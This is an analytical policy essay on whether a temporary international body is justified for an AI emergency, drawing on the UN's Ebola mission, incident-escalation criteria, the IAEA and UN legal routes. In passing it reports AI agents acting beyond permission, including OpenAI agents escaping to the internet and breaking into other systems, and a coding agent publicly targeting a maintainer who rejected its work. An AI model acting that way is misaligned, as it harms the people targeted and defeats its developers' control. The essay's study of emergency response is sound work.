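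Agreeing on the mission's job took longer. Ban's letter listed 12 critical actions, from tracing infected people to food security and economic recovery. They would cost almost $1 billion over six months, according to the United Nations' *Gravely Concerned over Ebola Outbreak in West Africa, General Assembly Adopts Resolution*. UNMEER never had the money or the specialists for all 12. At a conference in Accra in mid-October, UN agencies settled on four lines of work: finding cases and tracing their contacts, treating patients, burying the dead safely, and winning the support of local communities. Each had a lead agency, and UNMEER's role was to coordinate them and get others to fill any gaps.

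By then the broader promises had caused confusion. Some aid groups expected UNMEER to coordinate them as OCHA would have done. The president of Médecins Sans Frontières, one of the most important organisations in the response, still expected this in March 2015.

The UN's ordinary rules on hiring and buying were too slow for an emergency, so UNMEER had to request exceptions, much as other new missions had done in recent crises. It received ten "special measures", which sped up recruitment and gave the mission its own authority to buy equipment and later dispose of it. The review calls these measures vital to the rapid deployment. Afterwards Ban began to introduce standing measures that take effect when the UN certifies an emergency.

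### From command to coordination

By 14 October the mission had 84 international staff in the region, and by the end of December it had 211. Lupel and Snyder say it took roughly six to eight weeks to reach full operating capacity, which was fast by UN standards. In an article in the Global Observatory's *Reimagining Crisis Response*, however, they say it reached full capacity in December, which would mean it took at least ten weeks. Ban had written in September that cases were doubling about every three weeks. At that rate, cases would grow four- to sixfold in six to eight weeks.

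The special measures could not make up for the UN's shortage of specialists. Its central staff lists had few people in fields such as epidemiology and anthropology, so UNMEER had to borrow experts from UN agencies. The agencies had not agreed in advance on how to lend staff, and their employment rules sometimes differed. Ban's letter had also promised a senior WHO health official in the mission's leadership. The agencies agreed instead on a WHO representative who travelled around the region, and Nabarro often had to supply the medical strategy himself. The United Nations review found that it would have been better to have a senior WHO official in the mission permanently from the beginning.

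Banbury ran the first stage top-down, rather like a peacekeeping operation, which helped get vehicles, helicopters and supplies into the region. However, UNMEER planned largely without aid groups, local organisations or the communities where people were dying. Humanitarian agencies were used to less hierarchy and resented instructions from a distant headquarters.

In December 2014 UNMEER began to shift from commanding the response to coordinating it, partly because the agencies pressed for the change. The shift sped up in January under a new head, Ismail Ould Cheikh Ahmed, who concentrated on partnerships and gave more weight to the country offices. In February UNMEER set up a Coordination Board, which gave the main UN agencies and the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies a say in running the response. In April Peter Graaff became UNMEER's third head in seven months.

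Many of the people interviewed for the review still thought that an acute outbreak needs someone in command, but they complained that UNMEER had given orders before winning the cooperation of those meant to carry them out. Responders' needs had also changed. In the autumn, the region was short of treatment beds, burial teams and transport, which a central office can send. By the spring, responders needed local knowledge to follow scattered cases through remote districts.

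UNMEER's best-known success came during this change, when it supported a surge of work around Sierra Leone's capital in November 2014. It brought in a team with senior WHO experts and flew in equipment, including a European Union laboratory from Liberia. The response around the capital moved away from large treatment centres, which were poorly suited to a virus that kept appearing in new places. When Ebola reached Mali, the mission's regional structure again let it send equipment from Liberia at once, and responders soon contained the outbreak.

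### Closing the mission

Ban had promised to disband UNMEER when Ebola no longer posed a grave threat to the people of the infected countries. He had no transition plan at first, but the mission's leaders began to prepare one in February 2015. People on the ground objected when they heard about it, fearing that the announcement would make the outbreak seem over and discourage donors while Guinea and Sierra Leone still had cases.

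The office in Mali closed on 31 March. The Liberia office closed on 30 April according to the UN's Controller, but on 31 May according to the later review. The Accra headquarters closed by 31 May, except as a transit hub, and the offices in Guinea and Sierra Leone closed on 31 July. The next day, WHO took over the UN's Ebola emergency response through a group of agencies it led. The crisis managers stayed on under WHO until cases reached zero, while the UN's permanent country representatives led the recovery.

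New cases appeared after the epidemic was declared over, because the virus can persist in survivors, but responders contained them quickly. This makes it hard to argue that UNMEER closed disastrously early. When it handed the response over to WHO, the outbreak was much smaller than the one that had overwhelmed WHO in 2014.

The administrative closing, or liquidation, took one more month. The UN had to settle accounts and move or give away property in five countries, and it had sent too few property specialists at the start. UNMEER disposed of 297 pieces of equipment and almost 22,000 consumable items before officials approved their transfer in August 2015. Other UN missions received equipment with an inventory value of about $9.2 million, and governments and non-governmental organisations received about $10.1 million worth.

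### How well did it work?

The Secretary-General's review drew on 175 interviews, three round tables and visits to Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. Representatives of 22 countries attended the first round table. UNMEER's three former leaders and the heads of 20 UN agencies and departments attended the second. The third, in Dakar, brought together 40 people from the affected governments, aid groups, donors and UN regional offices.

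Interviews and round tables are a good way to find out what the participants thought of the mission, but a poor way to measure its effect on the epidemic. Many of the people questioned had helped to run the response, and the review came from the office that created UNMEER. Lupel and Snyder's institute helped to conduct the review, and their report uses some of the same interviews and round tables. Their report is therefore only partly independent of the review, and agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it seems.

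The praise for UNMEER's crisis managers is among the more convincing findings because some of it came from UN agencies, which had been among the mission's sharpest critics. The managers could call in ministers, donors and UN agencies more easily than the UN's regular country representatives could. When the mission closed, the heads of the agencies unanimously asked to keep the managers.

The transport operation was useful too. By February 2015, UNMEER and the UN's Humanitarian Air Service had together flown 10,346 passengers on 2,078 flights. UNMEER also donated 359 of its vehicles to partners, which helped epidemiologists reach outlying districts. UNMEER was less successful when it tried to provide services that others already had. It gave up a plan to centralise purchasing because the agencies had their own supply chains for protective clothing and other essentials.

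Coordination in the districts was weak. Some of the UNMEER managers sent there lacked the experience or seniority to direct other organisations, although OCHA kept lists of trained coordinators for this work. More than 140 OCHA staff supported the response, but the office never deployed at full strength because there was no level-three declaration. UNMEER also introduced new procedures that aid workers had to learn during the emergency.

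UNMEER met most of its targets. Its 60-day targets were to isolate 70% of patients and carry out 70% of burials safely. By 1 December, Liberia and Guinea were isolating more than 70% of patients, as was Sierra Leone except in four western districts. About 95% of burials in Liberia and Sierra Leone were safe by then, as were 88% in Guinea. After 90 days there were enough burial teams for every death, but responders missed the target of isolating every patient.

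UNMEER deserves only part of the credit for these numbers. National health workers and Médecins Sans Frontières had been working for months before it arrived, and American, British and Cuban teams arrived in large numbers around the same time. Some scholars believe villagers may have done more than anyone else to reverse the epidemic by changing how they cared for the sick and buried the dead.

Differences between the three countries also suggest that existing resources mattered a lot. Liberia had strong national leadership and a UN peacekeeping mission whose equipment was available before UNMEER existed. Sierra Leone had substantial British support. Guinea had none of these, and by some accounts its response was slower. UNMEER operated in all three countries, so its presence alone cannot explain the difference.

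### Did the mission raise $5.1 billion?

By January 2015, the Ebola response as a whole had received $5.1 billion from governments, international financial institutions and private donors. Most of that money never passed through UNMEER. Global Observatory says that the mission itself had received the $5.1 billion, up from $155 million by September 2014, but the same researchers' full report makes clear that the total was for the whole response.

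The mission's own budget was small by comparison. Ban at first proposed $189.6 million for UNMEER and the Special Envoy's office, according to the United Nations' *Concerns Aired over Ebola Response Operation’s Top-Heavy Staff Structure*. The two had spent $63.3 million by the end of March 2015 and expected to spend another $24.6 million by the end of September. The total, about $88 million, is less than 2% of $5.1 billion.

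The two funding figures also measure different things. The $155 million had already been delivered, whereas donors had disbursed only 49% of the $5.1 billion, or about $2.5 billion. Delivered funding still grew roughly sixteenfold in about four months.

UNMEER probably deserves some of the credit for this. Several UN agencies said in the review that its creation had helped them raise money. But the United States had announced a large aid programme before the Security Council met on 18 September, and Britain had promised 700 treatment beds the day before. The presidents' appeal, the alarming projections and the fear of Ebola reaching other continents would have led donors to give more even without UNMEER.

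UNMEER's access to the UN's regular budget was a more certain advantage. All member states must pay into this budget, so UNMEER could obtain vehicles and helicopters before voluntary donations arrived. A separate trust fund then paid to fill urgent gaps, and each crisis manager had $1 million for small projects such as paying response workers.

### Was a new mission necessary?

An independent panel convened by Harvard and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine complained in 2015 that UNMEER had bypassed OCHA and made it even less clear who was responsible for what. Researchers at the Overseas Development Institute, a British think tank, thought an early level-three declaration could have given the UN's country teams more leadership. On this view, the agencies' failure to use their own emergency procedure created much of the gap that UNMEER was meant to fill.

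The High-Level Panel on the Global Response to Health Crises, which Ban had appointed to recommend improvements, gave a reason for the decision in its February 2016 report. According to Lupel and Snyder, the panel wrote that the humanitarian system was designed for humanitarian catastrophes, and that some people felt it would not provide the command needed to stop an epidemic. That is plausible, but it is not evidence that the system would have failed. Aid agencies used the system's sector-by-sector coordination groups, known as clusters, only in Liberia, so nobody knows how well the system would have worked across the region with WHO's expertise and the Secretary-General's backing.

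UN member states objected instead to the number of highly paid officials. The mission's head and the Special Envoy were both Under-Secretaries-General, and the three crisis managers were one rank below. The budget advisers and the developing countries in the Group of 77 doubted that the UN needed two people at the higher rank. According to the review, the ranks were needed because only senior officials could deal with presidents and the heads of UN agencies. That seems a fair argument for the crisis managers, whose access was their main strength, but a weaker one for having both a Special Envoy and a head of mission.

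African governments also agreed with the budget advisers that the assumptions behind Ban's first full budget had been unrealistic. They said members would have paid over $100 million too much if the Assembly had approved it. Some overestimation was unavoidable when the experts were projecting exponential growth. The Assembly limited its effect by authorising money in stages and asking for revised budgets as the epidemic changed.

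The Boston Consulting Group, which had advised WHO on the plan's targets, later called the whole response too "virus centric" and not sufficiently "people focused". Patients with other diseases went untreated while health services concentrated on Ebola. UNMEER is only partly to blame. Its agreed job was to stop the epidemic, and it would probably have done that worse if it had also tried to run schools and food programmes.

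The UN's own review supports a similar mission in future only if it is lighter and makes more use of existing organisations. Like the critics, the review favours keeping OCHA's coordinators and the agencies' supply chains. The review and the critics disagree on whether a senior leader could have taken charge of WHO and the other agencies without a new organisation to support them. UNMEER's experience does not show who is right, because its leaders had both the Secretary-General's personal support and a mission of their own.

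### What would be different in an AI emergency?

The Ebola epidemic grew fast, but it lasted long enough for the UN to make mistakes and correct them. UNMEER spent weeks recruiting staff and changed its management style after three months, while the emergency was still going on. The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face lasted three days. If the UN had started creating a mission on the first day and moved as fast as it did in 2014, the attack would have ended before the UN reached the stage of answering the presidents' letter. An AI emergency would have to last for weeks, or keep recurring, for a body like UNMEER to help with the response rather than the inquiry afterwards.

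Much of UNMEER's work also depended on knowing where the patients were, which allowed it, for example, to move a laboratory from Liberia to Sierra Leone. In an AI incident, the developer, the servers and the victims may be on different continents, and responders may need access to the developer's records more than they need to be near the victims. Helicopters and a regional headquarters would be little use for that, although a damaged power grid or hospital system could still need help on site.

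Doctors knew in 2014 that they could stop Ebola from spreading by isolating patients, tracing contacts and burying the dead safely, even without a licensed vaccine. The UN's task was mainly to help them do this on a much larger scale. Nobody may know at first how to stop a misbehaving AI model, and many more staff would not necessarily find out sooner. The end of an epidemic is also fairly easy to recognise because new cases stop, whereas a stolen copy of a model can sit unnoticed on a private server, so a temporary body might not know when its task was done.

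Even in an emergency that moves quickly or has no known location, it would still help to have a senior leader with direct access to heads of government, money that does not depend on donations, and staff whom other organisations have agreed in advance to lend. Governments could arrange all of these without first deciding whether to create a new body.

### What the UN did in Congo

When Ebola broke out in eastern Congo in August 2018, the UN did not create another UNMEER. In 2016 the Inter-Agency Standing Committee had adopted a procedure for activating its highest level of response to infectious disease outbreaks, which gave WHO's Director-General a formal role in the decision. WHO, which had also set up a Health Emergencies Programme with its own operational staff since 2014, supported Congo's health ministry from the first days of the outbreak.

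This did not prevent all the old problems. Armed groups attacked health workers, and many local people distrusted a response that seemed to focus only on Ebola. In May 2019, nearly ten months into the outbreak, the UN appointed David Gressly as its Emergency Ebola Response Coordinator to deal with security, politics and the work of the different agencies, while WHO continued to lead on health. That month the committee also activated its system-wide "scale-up", which had replaced the level-three declaration it did not make in 2014.

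Gressly's role was much like that of an UNMEER crisis manager, but the UN did not create a new mission around it. He was already deputy head of the UN peacekeeping mission in Congo, which had offices, aircraft and troops there. The outbreak ended in June 2020 after 3,470 cases and 2,287 deaths, far fewer than in West Africa. Better coordination may have helped, but responders in Congo also had a vaccine, which they gave to more than 300,000 people.

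## When is a new temporary body justified?

The Ebola outbreak in Congo needed an international response, but the UN managed it without creating a new mission. In an AI emergency, governments would likewise have to decide whether the incident needs international coordination, and then whether existing institutions can provide it. A new body makes sense only if those institutions cannot, so the severity of an incident does not justify one by itself.

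### Does the incident need international coordination?

Gomez and colleagues developed eight criteria for this decision, which the assessor applies in order. They started with 27 features of incidents, collected from AI laws, incident databases and the rules of other fields, such as public health and finance. They kept a feature only if it affects the decision, has a precedent in another framework, and is something an assessor could realistically find out.

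The assessor escalates an incident that needs international coordination, issues an alert if other countries need information or support, and discards the incident if it needs no international response.

| Criterion | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI causation | Was AI a cause, and how confident is the assessor? | If not, discard |
| 2. Scope | Does the law exclude this kind of system, such as military AI? | If so, discard |
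| 3. Immediate escalation | Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control of it? | If so, escalate, even without proof of harm |
| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? | If so, assess them together |
| 5. Harm | What kind of harm has occurred, and is it "severe" (level 4) or "catastrophic" (level 5)? | If severe or worse, escalate if criterion 6 also applies |
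| 6. Spread across borders | Does containment require international coordination? | If so, escalate if the harm is severe; otherwise consider an alert |
| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | If so, a separate ground for escalation |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrow escape reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share? | If so, alert |

Severe harm in one country does not normally justify escalation. If an AI system disabled a national railway's signals, that country's authorities would usually handle the case, even if many people died. It would become an international matter if the same fault were spreading to railways in other countries.

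To decide whether an incident needs international coordination under Criterion 6, the assessor looks at how the harm spreads and how fast, which countries it has reached, whether anyone can contain it, and whether some of those countries lack the capacity to cope. Without these smaller questions, the criterion would sound circular, because the need for coordination would be both the test and the conclusion.

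Gomez and colleagues then tried the criteria on ten incidents. For each, they asked whether the criteria would have led to escalation, when, and on what evidence available at the time. They also varied the details, such as the number of countries affected, to see what would change the result.

Five incidents led to escalation. In one, state-sponsored hackers linked to China used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries. In another, a Russian operation spread fake news articles with money from Russian military intelligence. A second Russian operation used more than 280 websites to plant propaganda in AI training data, and an audit found that ten major chatbots repeated claims from those websites 33% of the time. In the other two incidents, Grok generated large numbers of sexualised images, and ChatGPT users showed signs of psychological harm.

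Two incidents led to an alert. In one, security researchers got into an exposed database of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes and found about 1.5 million access tokens. In the other, an AI coding agent researched a software maintainer who had rejected its work, then publicly targeted the maintainer.

The researchers discarded the remaining three. One was an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, in which AI's role was unconfirmed. Another was the Israeli army's reported use of AI to identify targets, which fell under the military exclusion. The last was OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting. AI might have helped detect the danger, but it had not caused the shooting.

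Gomez and colleagues conclude that the criteria work reliably for sudden, severe incidents in which AI's role is clear. Ten cases are weak evidence for this, especially since the same team wrote and applied the criteria and had no independent list of incidents that deserved escalation. The Grok and ChatGPT results are also debatable. Both cases led to escalation because their combined harm counted as severe, but the researchers note that neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm. Both scored level 3 in several categories, and the severity scale has no rule for adding these up. The researchers' own judgement probably mattered as much as the criteria.

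None of the five escalated cases obviously called for a new body. Anthropic had already disrupted the espionage campaign, and national cyber teams could warn other possible targets. Grok's images came from a single company, so regulators knew whom to deal with. The Russian operations were a long-term problem for intelligence agencies and the companies whose models had absorbed the propaganda.

The OpenAI break-ins of 2026 show how much the wording of criterion 3 matters. In late May, OpenAI staff noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. If that counted as a loss of developer control, it called for international escalation about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. But developers may see minor escapes fairly often, and if foreign governments heard about all of them, they would struggle to pick out the serious ones. The criterion needs a minimum level of severity, such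 as an agent entering somebody else's system or continuing to run after its developer tries to stop it.

### What could the criteria miss?

Gomez and colleagues would escalate before harm is confirmed if three conditions all hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the source of the danger and its results. A leak of model weights could easily meet all three. The developer is usually the only one to notice a leak and has the least incentive to report it, which is the paper's main argument for mandatory reporting.

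Reports from developers would not reveal everything, though. Intelligence analysts, journalists and outside auditors uncovered the Russian operations, and the paper argues that even complete data from every AI company would have missed them. Whoever decides on escalation therefore also needs information from analysts, journalists and auditors.

Harm that builds up from many small events is also easy to miss. EU financial rules address this by requiring financial firms to add up computer failures that share a cause. The rules also set thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption or effects in at least two member states. Criterion 4 adopts the idea of grouping incidents, but an assessor can do this across AI companies only if the companies share their data.

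Continuous harm is harder still, because psychological harm among chatbot users occurs in many countries every day and so always meets the cross-border criteria. Gomez and colleagues suggest monitoring the normal rate of such harm and escalating when it rises sharply, much as banks do with fraud losses. That isn't possible yet, because companies publish only occasional studies that measure different things. OpenAI counts users who show certain psychiatric risk factors, while Anthropic looks for conversations that could "disempower" the user. The companies would first have to agree on categories and then monitor them continuously.

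The criteria may also take too long to meet when nobody knows whether AI is involved. Jon Truby, a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore, expects the first signs of an AI emergency to look like an ordinary outage or security failure (*The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, apparently first published in *TIME*). He would define an AI emergency as an extraordinary event that risks severe cross-border harm and exceeds any single country's capacity, even if AI is only one of several plausible causes. This definition suits the first hours better, because responders who wait for proof may lose the chance to contain the damage. Criterion 1 allows for different levels of confidence, so one solution would be to issue an alert on suspicion and escalate only when the evidence is stronger.

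The criteria do not cover military AI where the law excludes it. An assessor following them would therefore dismiss a case in which a military system ran out of control, even if it endangered several countries.

### Which gaps could justify a new body?

If an incident does need coordination, governments can check existing institutions for five kinds of gap:

- **Mandate:** does any institution have the task of dealing with this kind of emergency?
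- **Capacity:** does it have enough of the right people, equipment and money?
- **Authority:** can anyone order the necessary measures, such as switching off servers or handing over records?
- **Membership:** do the countries that matter belong to it?
- **Trust:** will those countries and the companies involved accept its leadership and its findings?

A gap justifies a new body only if the body would actually close it and no simpler measure would do so in time.

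Gaps in mandate are common in AI. When Grok was producing sexualised images, each government acted on its own timetable and under its own laws, and none could act for the others. Just Security, an American law and policy site, complains that Grok could therefore continue to generate the images for users in some countries. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime has a 24-hour network of contact points, but only for the convention's members and for police cooperation. Still, gaps in mandate are often the easiest to close without a new body, because an existing institution can take on an extra task or its head can appoint a coordinator, as the UN did in Congo.

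*The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* points to a gap in capacity, since no technical team is standing by to diagnose and contain harm from AI. But most of the people who could do this work already work at AI companies, safety institutes and security firms. A new body would have to borrow them, as the UN's Ebola mission borrowed epidemiologists, and their employers would have fewer experts for their own response. The body would add capacity only if it brought in people or money that existing institutions couldn't get.

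A new body helps least when the problem is a lack of authority, because it has only the powers that governments give it. Chatham House wants governments to prepare domestic, court-supervised emergency powers so that they can quickly demand data and temporarily restrict an AI service. A government with such powers can act on servers in its territory without an international body. If it refuses to use them, a new body could not force it to, at least without a binding decision of the UN Security Council.

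The case for a new body is strongest when existing bodies lack the necessary members or trust. China was not a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes. If copies of an American model were running out of control on Chinese servers, the two governments might accept a joint team for that one emergency more readily than admit each other's experts to a permanent network. A joint team's findings could also be more credible. Chatham House recalls that competing accounts of the origins of COVID-19 fuelled political division and conspiracy theories in the absence of evidence.

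However, a new body does not automatically have anyone's trust. Rival governments would have to agree during an emergency on who leads it and what its members may see. Each would also need to believe that it had more to gain from shared evidence than from controlling the public account of the incident.

Suppose thieves steal a leading American AI model, and copies of it attack hospitals in 20 countries for several months from servers in the United States and China. National cyber teams can help the hospitals, and each government can shut down the servers on its own territory. But neither government believes the other's reports about how many copies are left, and no existing group of experts is acceptable to both. A small joint team to check those reports could be worth creating. If all the servers were in France and Germany, the same attacks would probably not justify a new team, because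 the two countries already have common institutions and established channels between their cyber teams.

### Would a new body arrive in time?

A body that fills a real gap is still useless if the emergency ends before it can start work. As an illustration, a new body helps only if

g × (T − s) > c

where g is the harm it averts per day once it is working, T is the length of the emergency in days, and s is the number of days it takes to set up. The cost c includes the work that borrowed staff leave undone elsewhere and any confusion about who is in charge, expressed in the same units as the harm. If the emergency is over before the body is ready, the body averts nothing, but governments still bear at least part of the cost.

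The UN founded its Ebola mission 42 days after WHO declared an international emergency. At that speed, a new body would have 258 useful days in a 300-day emergency and none in a 14-day one. The result changes a good deal with the choice of starting and finishing points:

| Set-up time | Useful days in a 14-day emergency | In a 60-day emergency | In a 300-day emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days: a hypothetical team ready in advance | 11 | 57 | 297 |
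| 21 days: the three presidents' appeal to the Ebola mission's founding | 0 | 39 | 279 |
| 42 days: WHO's declaration to the mission's founding | 0 | 18 | 258 |
| 84 days: WHO's declaration to the mission's full capacity, on the shortest estimate | 0 | 0 | 216 |

The body must be useful for long enough to make up for its cost, c. If it takes 42 days to set up and c equals the harm it could avert in ten days, the emergency must last more than 52 days for the body to be worthwhile.

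The hardest number to estimate is g. It should include only harm that existing institutions would not have prevented, and it can change during the emergency. As Ebola cases multiplied, for example, the same number of staff could deal with a much smaller share of them. Governments also don't know at the start how long an emergency will last, so they would have to commit to a body based on a guess. They could limit the loss if they guess wrong by starting with a small team.

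The length of an emergency depends partly on how governments define it. The attack on Hugging Face was too short for a new body to help, but OpenAI's agents entered other organisations' systems several times between June and the autumn. If governments had grouped these break-ins by their common cause, as criterion 4 suggests, the emergency would have lasted months. A new body would then have had enough time to act, but perhaps little to do, since OpenAI could stop its own agents.

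The inequality applies to a body that tries to limit harm during an emergency. An inquiry can start afterward and still prevent the next one. Its main time limit is how long companies keep their records.

### Sending a mission from an existing institution

Governments can sometimes get a temporary mission from an existing organisation instead of founding a new one. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked agency that inspects nuclear facilities and promotes nuclear safety, can send its own temporary missions.

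In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl accident, governments adopted a convention on assistance in nuclear emergencies. A member country can ask other members or the IAEA for help, even if the accident happened elsewhere. It specifies the help it needs, and the others quickly decide what they can provide. Members tell the IAEA in advance which experts and equipment they could make available. The country that asked for help normally directs the work on its territory, which makes it easier to accept foreign teams.

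The IAEA's mission to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine shows what a standing institution can do in a more hostile setting. Russian forces seized the plant in March 2022. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, led a team of experts to the plant, arriving on 1 September. Some of them stayed, and the agency rotated its staff to keep a continuous presence there. The mission had a specific place and purpose, but it used the IAEA's existing staff, leadership and legal status, so nobody had to found a new organisation to employ the inspectors.

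The team still took almost six months to reach the Zaporizhzhia plant, mainly because the agency had to negotiate access and a safe route through a war zone. An existing institution can assemble experts quickly, but it may have to wait just as long as a new one for permission to enter. The delay mattered less than it would in a short emergency because the danger at the plant lasted for years. Once there, the inspectors could report on damage and check safety systems, but they could not make either army stop fighting.

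An AI mission of this kind would need a host with technical experts, a recognised role in emergencies and agreements on access. No institution has all three for AI. The IAEA also had decades of experience with nuclear plants and knew where this one was, whereas investigators of a rogue AI model might spend the first week working out which data centres to visit.

### Existing institutions, temporary teams or a permanent agency?

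Truby thinks governments already have the legal tools for an AI emergency and mainly need to agree on how and when to use them. He cites WHO's power to declare a global health emergency, treaties that require rapid notice of nuclear accidents, agreements that remove barriers to emergency satellite equipment, and the contact points for cybercrime. He proposes that governments add a common severity scale, a global coordinator and a system for exchanging incident reports within minutes. They would also prepare ways to reach the public by radio, and containment measures such as slowing risky AI services or running infrastructure by hand.

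He would base these arrangements at the UN so that they include countries with little AI expertise and do not depend on rival alliances. His later article, *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, from NUS's Centre for International Law, also calls for a single authorised channel for communication and containment.

The treaties Truby cites are good evidence that agreed triggers and contact points save time, but weaker evidence that governments already have the tools to handle AI incidents. A nuclear treaty does not oblige anyone to report a runaway AI model, and WHO has no obvious grounds for declaring an emergency if the model threatens power grids and banks. Governments would still have to negotiate new triggers and powers. Truby's global coordinator would also need staff and a mandate, so his plan may be closer to a small temporary body than his opposition to new institutions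 suggests.

The commitments that French President Emmanuel Macron announced on 9 November 2026 also rely on existing companies and governments. Under the Paris text, AI developers promise to disclose known risks and provide ways to interrupt their models (Libnanews, 2026). They also support independent evaluations that cover malicious use and loss of control, and the non-sensitive results go into a public directory. Seven companies took part, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. By the end of November, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Macron wants acceptance of the principles to become a condition of market access.

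The French announcement gave no timetable and no penalties for developers that break their promises. If developers keep their promises, better incident reports would help governments decide sooner whether to escalate, and a tested way to interrupt a model could end some emergencies before anyone needs a new body. But a mechanism that interrupts a model on the developer's computers would not stop a stolen copy running elsewhere.

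Chatham House proposes cross-border teams of technical experts that would help diagnose the threat, limit its spread and coordinate the response. It thinks allied countries' AI safety institutes should set up the first teams because they already trust one another and share intelligence. The institutes' international network could host the teams permanently if governments widened its mandate. Chatham House sees a formal crisis organisation as possible later, when relations between the major powers allow it.

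This is probably the most practical of the current proposals. The institutes already have the experts and the contacts with developers, so a team could be set up before an emergency and start work within days. But the trust that helps allies cooperate quickly may also make China unwilling to accept the institutes' findings. If an incident involves both China and the United States, the two governments might still need a separate joint team.

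Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) supports its preference for existing institutions with case studies of earlier crises. Chernobyl led to new rules on nuclear safety, and the WannaCry cyberattacks of 2017 strengthened national cyber authorities. The financial crisis of 2007–08 produced a new body, the Financial Stability Board, but it replaced a smaller forum with much the same purpose. These fields already had experienced institutions. AI has fewer, so the finding may not apply as well to it.

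Others want a permanent body. On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called on UN members to build on existing mechanisms and consider a new international body. The new body would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The signatories, who included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, also asked governments to share reports of serious incidents.

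The proposed body would react mainly to what AI models can do, so it might meet before an emergency began, which would give governments more time to agree on a response. A meeting of the right governments would also be a natural place to approve an emergency team, though the statement does not propose one.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. Not signing does not always mean opposition, since France launched its own appeal seven weeks later and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. But without the United States and China, the body would have no reliable access to many of the leading developers.

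NUS's *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* accepts that both are indispensable in the long run, but proposes that countries such as Britain, France, Singapore and India start building a durable institution without them if necessary. That could work for standards and training, but it is riskier for emergency response, where the missing members might control the model, the servers and the evidence.

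UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a broader framework to manage AI risks and wants countries to develop it within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). In September he asked the leading AI countries to share information about emerging dangers and called for "credible and independent oversight" (Cyprus Mail, *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars*, 2026). He repeated the call on 23 November at an AI safety summit in Barbados, where he also spoke of common terminology and shared lessons from serious incidents (WAM, *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards*, 2026).

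In Barbados, Guterres asked governments to begin discussions. He leaves office on 31 December, so his successor will have to persuade them to finish. A framework might not include an emergency team, but common definitions and incident reports would make it easier to decide when to send one.

The choice between temporary and permanent bodies also depends on how often emergencies happen. Governments must set up a new temporary body for each one, and much of its experience leaves with the staff when it closes. A permanent agency needs setting up only once, but governments must pay for it even in quiet years. A temporary body is probably better for a single long emergency involving an unusual set of countries. If break-ins like those of 2026 become routine, governments would do better to build an institution that can send its own missions, as the IAEA does.

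## How can a temporary international body be created quickly?

A temporary body needs a legal basis before it can hire staff, spend money or ask anyone for records. Governments have at least six ways to provide one, and how quickly each works depends mostly on who has to agree to it.

| Route | Who must agree | Whom it can bind | Who pays | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council resolution | 9 of 15 members, with no permanent member against | All UN members, if the Council makes its decision binding | UN members, through a budget that the General Assembly approves | A veto |
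| UN General Assembly resolution | A majority of those voting, or two-thirds on important questions | Only the UN's own staff and budget | UN members or voluntary donors | States that refuse access |
| Decision of the UN Secretary-General | The Secretary-General | UN staff under his direction | Existing UN funds, then donors | Lack of money and cooperation |
| Decision of a standing organisation | Its head or governing body | Its members, as far as its rules allow | Its own budget | A narrow mandate or missing members |
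| Agreement among willing states | Each participating state | The participants | The participants | The state with the evidence stays out |
| Informal centre | Its organisers and host | Nobody | Donors | Nobody has to share anything |

### The Security Council

The Security Council can act within days. On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, and four days later the Council unanimously demanded safe access to the crash site. Article 29 of the UN Charter lets the Council create subsidiary bodies, and Article 25 obliges UN members to carry out its decisions. Under Article 41 it can order measures short of force, including the interruption of "telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication". That wording seems broad enough to cover an order to disconnect servers running a dangerous model. The order would bind states, which would need their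 own laws to make a cloud company obey.

The Council's weakness is that any of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto its resolutions. Russia was able to support the resolution on access to the MH17 site because the text accused nobody, but a year later it vetoed a tribunal to try the people responsible. In May 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres told the Council that it too often fails to act "with unity and purpose", as allAfrica's *Wars and Geopolitical Divisions Constitute 'Dangerous Erosion' of World Order* reports.

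The veto is a particular problem for AI because most leading developers are in the United States and China, so a serious incident at one of them will usually involve a government that can block the response. Article 27(3) of the Charter is a partial safeguard. It requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement. In the *Pact for the Future*, a political declaration of September 2024, UN members promised to respect this rule. But the rule doesn't apply to enforcement measures, such as an order to disconnect servers.

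The Council could still be useful when an incident harms both the United States and China. If a stolen model were attacking American and Chinese hospitals from a third country, neither government would have an obvious reason to protect that country.

### The General Assembly and the Syria mechanism

The UN General Assembly can create whatever subsidiary bodies it needs under Article 22 of the UN Charter, and it controls the UN budget under Article 17. No state can veto its decisions, which are put to a vote of all 193 members. However, it cannot order a state to do anything on the ground.

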